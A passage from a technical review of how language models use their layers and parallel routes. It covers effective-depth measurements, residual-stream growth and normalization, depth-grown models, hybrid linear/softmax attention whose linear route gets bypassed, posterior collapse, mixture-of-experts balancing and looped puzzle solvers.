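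Neither training for long reasoning nor harder tasks raised effective depth. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. By the first measure, effective depth on GSM8K was 67 percent for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 73 percent for its base model. For the instruction-tuned model of that size, it was 69 percent on a test of everyday language understanding, 73 percent on grade-school math and 69 percent on contest math. The reasoning models therefore seem to answer better because they write more text, while using their layers about the same way for each token.

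A more controlled study, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, April 2026), partly contradicts this. It tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on short stories about families. Each sentence gave one relationship, and the model had to combine between two and ten of them to name the relationship between two people, for example "grandson". The answer was always a single token, which avoids averaging over a long text.

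In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer was decodable with the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues also ran each story with one relationship changed and transplanted parts of the residual stream from the original run. Information about the changed relationship generally spread to other tokens in earlier layers in longer stories than in shorter ones. These models used more layers to combine information in longer stories, mainly by starting sooner, which is consistent with the finding that late layers do little combining.

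Training on the task had a larger effect. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of the stories. When they updated all the weights, the answers to longer stories formed in later layers, and the models used a much larger share of their layers to move information between tokens. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models had no spare layers for longer chains. When the researchers used a method called LoRA to change only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. In these models, the logit lens showed little difference between easy and hard stories, but the transplants still showed that longer stories involved more layers.

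Training a model on arithmetic from the start can also increase its use of depth. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on arithmetic alone and examined four problems. These models used more layers for later steps, especially if the loss covered only the answers. Predicting the questions may take up capacity, because much of a question is unpredictable. A design that reused the same layers at different depths used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer. When they instead trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic for 10,000 more steps, only the last one or two tokens before the answer showed a difference. The fixed use of depth in ordinary language models therefore seems to come partly from what they are trained on and to be hard to change later.

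### Do deeper models compute anything new?

A deeper model might compute things that a shallower one can't, or it might do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tried to find out which by predicting the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They fitted a linear map for each of the 1,344 pairs of layers and measured its error relative to the length of the target vector. The best matches were between layers at similar relative depths, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer about halfway through the large one. If the large model had used its extra layers for something new, its last layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

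They conclude that the larger model is probably a stretched version of the smaller one. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the error measure depends mostly on the largest components of the vector. If the larger model computed something new and stored it in a small component, the error would barely rise, even if the model relied on that result to solve harder problems. The diagonal therefore shows that the two models share a broad progression from input to prediction, but they could still differ in smaller ways in what they compute.

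A model can benefit from more layers even when its average layer does less. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted scores even after they accounted for two measures of width. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of depth from the effects of better data and longer training, so a cleaner test is to train models that differ only in depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) did this with models of 12 to 32 layers and found that the deeper ones used their layers less effectively. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that standard transformers kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512.

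The pattern also appears outside text and next-token prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models, including some that fill in missing parts of a sequence and some that gradually remove noise from it. In many of them, a subset of layers did most of the useful computation and the rest made small refinements. Next-token prediction therefore can't be the only cause, and researchers are now examining the residual stream, which nearly all these networks have.

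### Why each layer changes the stream less

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, give a simple derivation. Suppose that each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. The squared length of the sum is

‖v₁ + … + v_L‖² = Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + 2 Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different layers. The products vᵢ · vⱼ average zero because the directions are independent, so the expected squared length is L and the length is about √L. After 64 layers the stream has a length of about 8, and a new vector of length 1 is one eighth as long. It turns the stream by only about 7 degrees, whereas the second vector turned it by 45.

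A layer can keep its influence as the stream grows by writing longer vectors, but this requires larger weights. Normalization gives the layer an input of the same size whether the stream's length is 1 or 8, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights.

Real contributions aren't independent. If every layer wrote in the same direction, the stream would grow to length 64, and a new vector would be only 1/64 as long. If neighboring layers partly cancel each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found, the stream grows more slowly than it would with independent contributions. The derivation also predicts a smooth decline, with the relative contribution falling only from 0.158 to 0.156 between layers 40 and 41. Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, so something the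 model learned must add to the effect of accumulation.

The derivation affects how to read measures of effective depth, because some of them would find "idle" layers in any residual network. Sun and colleagues measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means opposite directions. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers scored below 0.2, which they take as a sign of redundancy. But a score of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, and if each layer wrote an independent vector of length 1, the scores would fall below 0.2 from the third vector onward, even though every layer added something new.

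*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) argues that a low effective depth, measured by the similarity between layers' representations, isn't direct evidence that a model underuses its layers. The accumulation of layer outputs in the residual stream is enough to make the ratio of effective to actual depth shrink as layers are added. Across sixteen models, those with at least 7 billion parameters had an effective depth of only 1.15 to 2.30 by this measure, although they had between 32 and 64 layers. The skipping experiments are less open to this objection because they measure what changes when a layer is missing. The objection still partly applies, because removing a layer's output changes the input of later layers only slightly when that output is a short vector and the stream is a long one.

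Sun and colleagues attribute the curse of depth to the placement of normalization. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes each layer's input but lets the stream grow. The older Post-LN normalizes the stream after each addition. If the stream and the new vector are perpendicular and both have length 1, their sum has length √2, and normalization shrinks both by that factor. After ten normalizations, the vector's length is 1/32. We would therefore expect the early layers of a Post-LN network to be the dispensable ones.

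This fits the evidence from BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, in which deleting late layers did substantial damage and deleting early ones did little. Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization was placed. They found the same pattern in the Post-LN model and the opposite pattern in the other. They measured the damage by accuracy on an easy science exam, and models this small may have had little accuracy to lose. Still, the controlled comparison is good evidence that the placement of normalization helps determine which layers become dispensable.

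Their mathematical argument for Pre-LN is less convincing. They show that the stream's variance σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, and that if the growth is exponential, very deep layers approach the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. But their formula multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer, which adds about σ to the variance and so gives quadratic growth. The near-identity behavior they measured in the late layers of LLaMA2-7B is better evidence than the exponential limit.

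### Slowing the growth of the stream

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. It adds no weights and needs no tuning. In their experiments, it slowed the growth of the residual stream and lowered the loss of models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. They attribute the gain to late layers contributing more.

The simple model above gives a reason to doubt that explanation. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer l writes a vector of length 1/√l. After 64 layers the squared length of the stream is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64, or about 4.7, so its length is about 2.2. The next layer adds a vector of length 0.12, about 6 percent of the stream's length. Without the scaling it would have added 12.5 percent. The scaling slows the growth of the stream but shrinks the outputs of late layers by a larger factor, unless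 training compensates with larger weights.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the explanation directly. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the scaling, and measured how much the models used their depth. The models with scaling had lower depth scores than the standard ones, and their intermediate predictions agreed with the final ones at earlier layers. The scaling lowered the loss slightly in the smaller model, from 2.18 to 2.16, and raised it in the larger one, from 1.96 to 1.97.

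Other results are mixed too. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) added LayerNorm Scaling to an 8-layer, 70-million-parameter model, and the training loss fell by about 0.4 percent. In *LayerRoPE*, models with the scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while standard models kept improving to much greater depths. Training length may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens, while Kapl and colleagues used 400 billion for the larger model, so the scaling may mainly speed up early training.

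Two other proposals limit the stream's growth. Franke and colleagues keep the stream's length roughly constant by replacing each addition with a weighted average of the old stream and the layer's output. Their models learned up to 40 percent faster than a standard design, with less than 3 percent more running time per step. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normalization with a bounded function, which restrained the stream's growth and made training 1.6 percent faster. As with LayerNorm Scaling, a shorter stream or a lower loss doesn't establish that the late layers do more.

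### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues had more success with models that start shallow and gain layers as they train. Training begins with a block of four layers. After a while, the researchers copy four layers from the middle, insert the copies next to the originals and continue training, during which the copies diverge from the originals. They repeat this until the model reaches its full depth, which is 24 layers for their 1.7-billion-parameter model. An existing method, MIDAS, copies a whole block, while the new variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle.

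On an artificial task that requires tracking the values of variables, the standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores. The table shows results for the models with 1.7 billion parameters. The last two columns are scores out of 100, and "simple reasoning" is a set of artificial tasks of this kind.

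| Training method | Loss | Math word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| Grown, MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| Grown, LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The grown models reasoned better than the standard one at nearly the same loss, and MIDAS trained 29 percent faster because the model had fewer layers for part of training. The finished models have the same architecture as the standard one, so how a model is trained can determine whether its late layers contribute substantially.

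It is less certain that greater use of depth caused the better reasoning. LayerNorm Scaling raised the simple-reasoning score by almost 10 points even though it reduced the use of late layers. Unlike the standard model, the grown models also have middle layers that form repeating blocks of four. Each position in a block has its own role, and swapping two neighboring blocks does little damage. This resembles a looped model, and the repetition itself may help with reasoning. After further training on mathematical text, LIDAS's advantage on word problems shrank from almost 5 points to about 1, but its advantage on simple reasoning stayed at about 10.

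### Letting layers choose what to read

Another remedy changes how the layers' outputs are combined. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a group at the Chinese company Moonshot, argues that adding up all outputs with equal weight dilutes each layer's contribution as depth grows. Their design lets each layer take its own weighted average of the earlier outputs. As *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the rule, layer l receives

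aₗ = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q · Norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · Norm(vⱼ))

where v₀ is the token's initial vector, vᵢ is the output of layer i, and q is a vector that layer l learns. This is attention across layers instead of across tokens. The query q is the same for every token, but the weights still vary with the input because the outputs do.

If q is zero, all the weights are equal, and after normalization the layer's input is the same as in an ordinary transformer. With a different q, a layer can put most of its weight on a few outputs. In an ordinary transformer, after 64 layers have written independent vectors, any one output is an eighth as long as the stream. With attention residuals, a later layer could give that output 90 percent of the weight, so it would make up nearly all of what the layer reads. A late layer therefore no longer has to write a very long vector to have a large effect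 on the input of later layers.

The model must keep all the earlier outputs in memory to do this. A version that uses less memory groups the layers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and applies attention only to the block totals. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the overhead for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in use, and describes the improvement as small but consistent.

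*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports an independent test of the block version by another developer. It lowered the loss of models with 5 to 15 billion parameters by about 0.017 and raised their English GSM8K scores by 4.9 points. These gains could come from late layers doing more, from easier training, or from early results reaching later layers undiluted. The design also doesn't force a model to use every layer. If all later layers learned to give one layer's output almost no weight, that layer would be idle, and the other layers would no longer have to compensate for its output. Repeating the skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues on models with and without attention residuals would show whether the design makes late layers do more or leaves some layers idle.

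## When a network has two routes to an answer, does it use both?

Successive layers can each add a little to the result, but if two mechanisms can supply the same information, the model may bypass one of them. Hybrid language models are built with two such mechanisms: softmax attention, which is precise but takes a lot of computation on long texts, and linear attention, which takes less computation but is less exact. Some trained hybrids use both and others bypass one, apparently depending on how their developers trained them.

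### Two ways to store a text

Softmax attention stores a key k and a value v for every token. At token t it adds kₜ and vₜ to the store, compares the query qₜ with all the stored keys, and outputs

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) vᵢ / Σ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query. The store grows with the text. Sliding-window attention limits it by keeping only the latest w tokens, so that both sums run from t − w + 1 to t.

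Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a feature map, a function that usually turns a vector into a list of positive numbers. The model can then add up the sums as it reads:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)ᵀ vₜ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

oₜ = φ(qₜ) Sₜ / (φ(qₜ) · zₜ)

The matrix S and the vector z stay the same size however long the text is. If keys, values and features all have 128 entries, S holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of a 64-token window. Full attention over 100,000 tokens stores 25.6 million.

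The fixed size reduces precision. Suppose φ has two entries, a first token stores the value 5 under (1, 0), and a second stores 9 under (0, 1). A query of (1, 0) returns 5. If a third token then stores 1 under (1, 0), the same query returns 3, the average of 5 and 1, and no later query can recover the two values separately. Softmax attention still has the first and third tokens' keys and can distinguish them if they differ even slightly.

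The two methods therefore seem to complement each other, with a window for exact recall of recent tokens and a linear state for everything older.

### A converted model that ignores its linear route

Training a hybrid from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups convert trained transformers instead. A leading method, LoLCATs, first trains the feature maps so that each layer's combined output matches that of the original softmax attention. It then fine-tunes the attention weights with LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

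In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) repeated this conversion with a 64-token window and a linear route that read only the tokens beyond it. They gave the two routes fixed, equal shares, so the model couldn't learn to reduce either one's share. Then they set each route's output to zero in turn. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33. The last column is a model that the LoLCATs team converted and released.

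| Active routes | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original full attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Removing the linear route did not lower the average score of Mistral-7B or the released model. It lowered Llama3-8B's average by 1.5 points, and about three-quarters of that drop came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. The released model's scores on individual tests did change, falling by 3.3 points on MMLU and rising by 4.0 on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

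The scores for the linear route alone are weaker evidence than they look. Conversion had trained that route to supply information from tokens outside the window, but the test also required it to handle nearby tokens. A route can fail that test and still be useful for distant tokens. Comparing both routes together with the window alone is the relevant test of whether the network bypasses the linear route.

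That comparison depends on the tests used. The converted Mistral-7B scored 68.35 on WinoGrande both with and without the linear route, as one would expect if nearly all the questions fit inside the window and left the linear route nothing to process. Developers had been judging conversions by tests like these, so they did not notice that the linear route was idle.

### Which training objective causes the bypass?

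Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to the first stage of conversion. They trained only the feature maps of Mistral-7B, with three different objectives, and tested the linear route alone after each. The LoLCATs objective is the squared error of the combined output:

‖o_full − o_hybrid‖²

With this objective, the linear route scored 35.41, one point more than with no attention at all. It scored 47.23 with an objective that compares the original output with the output of the linear route alone. A third objective compares attention weights instead of outputs. It minimizes −Σ αᵢ log α̂ᵢ, where αᵢ is the original softmax weight on token i and α̂ᵢ = φ(qₜ) · φ(kᵢ) / (φ(qₜ) · zₜ) is the weight that linear attention gives it. With this third objective, the linear route scored 46.94.

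The LoLCATs objective measures error only in the mixture of the two routes, so the linear route never has to be accurate by itself. The more closely the window already reproduces the original output, the less error remains for the linear route to learn from. The other two objectives leave the window out, so the linear route has to account for every token. This also gives them an advantage in the test, which again required the linear route to read nearby tokens.

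The choice of objective can't be the whole explanation, because a similar imbalance appears under a different objective. In Llama3-8B, the attention-weight objective left the linear route at 34.59, barely better than no attention. *Liger* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead converted Llama-3-8B by ordinary next-token prediction, without matching the original attention. Its hybrid, whose linear route has a forget gate, averaged 67.6, compared with 66.2 without the linear route and 54.2 without the window. Training the two routes together while the window is available seems to be enough to produce most of the imbalance.

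### Forcing the model to use both routes

Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three remedies. The first trains the feature maps without the window and adds the window only after training. The second, HedgeCATs, starts with the same feature-map training, then briefly fine-tunes the model with both routes active. The third, Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout, randomly switches the window off during fine-tuning, 90 percent of the time in the first pass through the data, 75 percent in the second and 50 percent after that. When the window is off, only the linear route can lower the loss.

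| Training | Mistral-7B, both routes | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama3-8B, both routes | Llama3-8B, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
| Window added at the end | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
| HedgeCATs, 1 pass | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| HedgeCATs, 5 passes | 65.34 | 64.90 | 68.09 | 66.37 |
| Window dropout, 5 passes | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |
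| Window dropout with a widening window, 5 passes | 61.42 | 60.49 | 67.45 | 64.03 |

The difference between a model's two scores shows how much it depends on the linear route. This difference was largest when the window was added at the end, at 4.4 points in Mistral-7B and 6.1 in Llama3-8B. The linear route in that Llama3-8B model was almost useless alone but added about six points to the window's score, so a network can use a route that performs poorly on its own.

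Fine-tuning with both routes active again reduced dependence on the linear route. After a single pass of HedgeCATs, removing that route from Mistral-7B lowered its score by only 0.8 points. Random dropout slowed the decline in dependence but didn't stop it. In Llama3-8B, the linear route contributed 5.5 points after one pass and 3.9 after five. The paper reports that all three remedies recover over 95 percent of the original performance, but that depends on the schedule. With dropout kept at 50 percent and the window widened from 4 tokens to 64, Mistral-7B ended at 61.42, or 90 percent of its original performance.

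### A window with four extra tokens

*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) compared converted models with a simpler method, which lets each token in an ordinary transformer attend only to the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent ones. This required no training. The first four tokens serve as attention sinks, and earlier work had shown that a plain window fails badly once the sink drops out of it.

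This 64-token window kept an average of 93.2 percent of the original MMLU score across eleven models, compared with 83.2 percent for LoLCATs and 62.2 percent for Liger on the models converted with those methods. The 93.2 percent figure is slightly too high because the table gives QwQ-32B exactly the same scores for the window as for full attention, which looks like a copying error. Without that model, the mean is about 92.5 percent.

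With the same window, five models that had scored between 50.8 and 82.1 percent on GSM8K math problems with full attention scored between 0.0 and 2.7 percent. On MMLU, the model answers with a single letter right after the question, so the latest 60 tokens often contain most of what it needs. On GSM8K, it has to write out a solution, and the problem slides out of the window before it finishes. With a 512-token window, the five models scored between 41.7 and 58.8 percent on GSM8K.

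The Llama-3.1-8B model converted with LoLCATs scored 0.6 percent on GSM8K, so its linear route evidently didn't keep the numbers in the problem available, as a working one would have. Linear attention can do better when a model has no other kind. QRWKV6, a conversion of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with no softmax attention left, scored 44.1 percent, against 75.1 for the original. But it also received at least ten times as much conversion training as LoLCATs, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 2.8 percent.

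Tests on long texts support the same conclusion. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to find a single planted fact in about 4,000 tokens. It succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with full attention and 19.6 percent with a 256-token window and sinks. LoLCATs and Liger, which add a linear route to a window of the same size, succeeded 2.2 and 0.6 percent of the time. Lan and colleagues trained Liger on inputs of 1,024 tokens. A linear route that fails on longer texts may be worse than none.

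The sinks also make it unclear what the linear route contributes in the repaired models. On HellaSwag, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B scored 75.94 with full attention. With Benfeghoul and colleagues' window, which apparently had no sinks, it scored 44.48, and adding a separately trained linear route raised this to 71.71. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested the same model with an untrained window and four sink tokens, and it scored 75.3. HellaSwag therefore needs very little distant content, and the linear route probably gained most of its 27 points by making up for the missing sinks. The repaired models do use linear attention, but short tests can't show that they use it for long-range memory.

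### Hybrids trained from scratch

Developers can also train both routes together from the first step, but this doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use both. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter hybrids that alternate sliding-window layers with recurrent ones. Widening the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens lowered perplexity from 2.551 to 2.523 and raised the average on short tests from 39.8 to 40.9. But the model with the widest window lost the most accuracy when retrieving facts from long texts.

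They attribute this to the recurrent layers getting too little training, since a wide window already covers most of what helps predict the next token. Their remedy, which resembles window dropout, was to choose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens at random for each batch. The resulting model retrieved much better than one with a fixed window of 2,048 and did about as well on short tests. Retrieval scores are only indirect evidence about the recurrent layers, but the remedy's success supports the explanation.

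Short tests are a poor guide here too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with different proportions of linear and full-attention layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on ordinary language tests stayed near 0.56 whatever the proportion. On a long-text recall test, models with only linear layers scored between 0.1 and 0.35. Most designs with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones scored around 0.42, the level of a full transformer.

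Another approach is to make the routes share one softmax. In the design of *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025), each query scores the slots of a compressed long-term memory together with the tokens in the window, and the long-term memory's share of the attention is

Σ_long exp(q · kᵢ) / (Σ_long exp(q · kᵢ) + Σ_window exp(q · kⱼ))

The share can change with every token, and the gradients of the two memories depend on each other. But nothing in the formula keeps the share from settling near zero.

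Some released hybrids clearly depend on both routes. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, in which all 36 blocks run attention and a Mamba-2 recurrence side by side and add the results. Zeroing either route throughout the model reduced MMLU accuracy from 57 percent to about 23 percent, slightly below chance. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the recurrence. In converted models, which have the same parallel layout, zeroing the linear route changed almost nothing.

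Their control limits what we can conclude from the accuracy scores. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen paths, some from each route, did about as much damage as zeroing one whole route, so a model this small may fail whenever it loses half its paths. The results for Qwen3.5-0.8B are even harder to interpret because its linear and softmax layers alternate and the researchers skipped whole layers, including the MLPs.

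### A linear block that sets the attention query

The most detailed evidence comes from November 2026. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, examined the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families, which place softmax layers among a larger number of linear ones. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2. As Wang and colleagues write the two rules, with k and v as columns, they are

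Mamba-2: Sₜ = γₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Gated DeltaNet: Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The gates γ and α fade the old memory by an amount that depends on the token. In the second rule, the term in parentheses also erases what the memory holds under the current key. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value replaces the old one completely, which avoids the averaging in the earlier example.

Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to answer appeared abruptly at layer 19, a softmax layer that finds the right pair and copies its value. Zeng and colleagues then intervened on the linear layers in blocks of three, leaving the MLPs in place.

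Removing the block just before layer 19 left accuracy at 1.00 because later softmax layers produced the answer instead. But the right answer's lead over a wrong one fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, and layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy alone would therefore not show that the model used the block. Transplanting the block's output at the final token from a prompt about a different key made the model give the other prompt's answer in 99 percent of cases, and no other block had any such effect.

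Layer 19 depends on the block for its query. It gave the right pair the most attention on only about half the prompts when the query was computed without the block, but on every prompt when the keys were computed without it. The block relies on its recurrent memory to shape the query. Copying only its recurrent state from the other prompt, just before the final token, redirected the answer in 99 percent of cases, while copying the block's input at that token never did. Linear attention thus stores which key the question named, and softmax attention finds the matching pair.

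For retrieval, the first linear block only has to convert each token into a form that later layers can use. Removing the block reduced accuracy to 0.01, but accuracy returned to 1.00 when Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed linear map that handled each token separately, so retrieval doesn't need the block's memory. Perplexity on ordinary text still rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so other uses of language need more of the block.

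The result for the block before layer 19 also depends on the prompt and the model. The table averages three prompt formats. When each pair gave the value first, removing the block lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 0.76. In the two largest models, several blocks share the role, and the researchers removed or transplanted them together.

| Model | Accuracy after removal (%) | Answers redirected by transplant (%) |
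|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

In Granite4.0-1B, removal reduced accuracy to almost zero. Among the first five Qwen models, the larger ones mostly withstood removal better, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues found for name-retrieving heads in Pythia. The last model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights on each token, is an exception. In Qwen3.5-27B, removal alone would have made five blocks, containing 15 of the model's 48 linear layers, look unused, although together they determine nearly every answer.

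### Why converted and native hybrids may differ

A converted model inherits weights that were trained with softmax attention. The window closely approximates that attention from the first step, while the linear route starts with an untrained feature map and has perhaps 20 to 40 million tokens of training to catch up. In a model trained from scratch, neither route is useful at first, and the rest of the network develops around both. During HedgeCATs fine-tuning, the model drifted back toward the window even though the linear route had already learned something, which suggests that the window's head start isn't the only reason converted models rely on it.

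The layout of the layers matters too. In the converted models, both routes sit in the same layer and their outputs are added, so one can stand in for the other. In Qwen3.5, three-quarters of the layers have no softmax attention, so information can move between tokens in those layers only through the linear route. A parallel layout doesn't have to lead to a bypass, as Falcon-H1 shows. But Falcon-H1's recurrence reads every token, including the nearest ones, whereas the linear route in Benfeghoul and colleagues' conversions reads only tokens more than 64 positions back. Recent tokens matter for almost every prediction, so Falcon-H1's recurrence gets a constant training signal.

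The studies also measured different things. Zeng and colleagues used short prompts, in which the linear block carries one item, the key in question, over a few tokens. Their results don't show that Qwen3.5 uses linear attention to remember distant text, which converted models fail to do. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one parallel design both from scratch and by conversion, then running the same ablations and long-text tests on both versions.

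### Latent variables that a decoder ignores

Researchers met an older form of the same problem in variational autoencoders. In these models an encoder turns an input x, such as a sentence, into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a latent variable z, a short vector meant to summarize x. A decoder then reconstructs x from a sample of z. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the difference between the encoder's output, q(z|x), and the prior, p(z), a fixed distribution that is the same for all inputs. This penalty is zero only if the two distributions are equal, in which case z carries no information about x.

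A strong decoder that predicts each word from the words before it has a second source of information, so it can model sentences well without z. Suppose recording a sentence's topic in z adds 3 units of penalty, but early in training the decoder can use the topic to improve reconstruction by only 1. Training then moves the encoder toward the prior. Once z is pure noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and the encoder no longer gets any signal that would make z informative. This is called posterior collapse. If the decoder can match the true distribution of sentences without z, ignoring z is an optimal solution, because using it could not raise the objective further.

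Samuel Bowman and colleagues encountered this problem in 2015 with an LSTM decoder and tried two remedies. They gradually raised the penalty's weight from zero, so that the decoder could learn to use z before the penalty became large. They also hid some of the previous words from the decoder at random, which weakens the competing route, as window dropout does. Unlike z, a bypassed linear route is not penalized by the training objective.

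### Routers that favor a few experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Here the routes compete from the start. An expert that happens to receive more tokens gets more training, improves, and scores higher, while experts that receive no tokens get no gradient from the data. Without a correction, the router may end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts.

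The usual correction adds a load-balancing term to the loss. A common form is

λ · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it, and λ a small constant. With eight experts and perfectly even routing, the sum is 8 · (1/8)² = 1/8 and the penalty is λ. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the penalty is 8λ.

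Balancing prevents complete collapse but doesn't make routing even. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) examined five released models trained with such terms, with the experts spread over 16 processors. It measured imbalance by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every processor receives the same number of tokens and approaches 1 if one receives them all. On English Wikipedia text, the coefficient was 0.105 in the most even model and about 0.24 in two others. The paper also reports that the busiest expert handled 14 to 31 times the average load. That is hard to reconcile with the settings it lists, because a model that sends each token to 6 of 64 experts can't give any expert more than 10.7 times the average.

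The Gini coefficient was up to 2.35 times as high on random tokens as on real text, so a test on artificial input would make the experts look less evenly used than they are. An even load wouldn't prove that all the experts are needed, since identical copies of one expert could share the tokens equally.

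## Do repeated passes and hidden reasoning steps add computation?

Some networks run the same layers many times before they answer. Each repeat of a layer takes as much computing time as a new layer of the same size, but a trained model may reach its final answer early and only reproduce it in later repeats. Small recursive puzzle solvers revise a draft answer over many rounds. Looped language models repeat a block of layers for every token. Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) replaces written reasoning steps with vectors that the model feeds back into itself.

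Repeated passes may contribute to the trained model's computation, or they may help during training but add little afterward. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the same trained weights with fewer passes or replace the passes' outputs.

### Puzzle solvers that revise their answers

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters and scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient attributed the result to a two-level structure inspired by the brain, in which a fast network handles details and a slow network plans.

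*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes one round as six network calls: the fast network updates its state twice, the slow network updates its state once, then both repeat this. The model reads a draft answer from the slow state, and the next round starts from the final states of this one. With four layers per call and 16 rounds, a puzzle passes through 384 layers in sequence. During training, each round has its own loss and weight update, which is called deep supervision.

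ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested which of these parts mattered in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32 percent on 100 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize then replaced the two-level network with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the rounds. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and the two were level when they ran only one round. HRM does more computation per round than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

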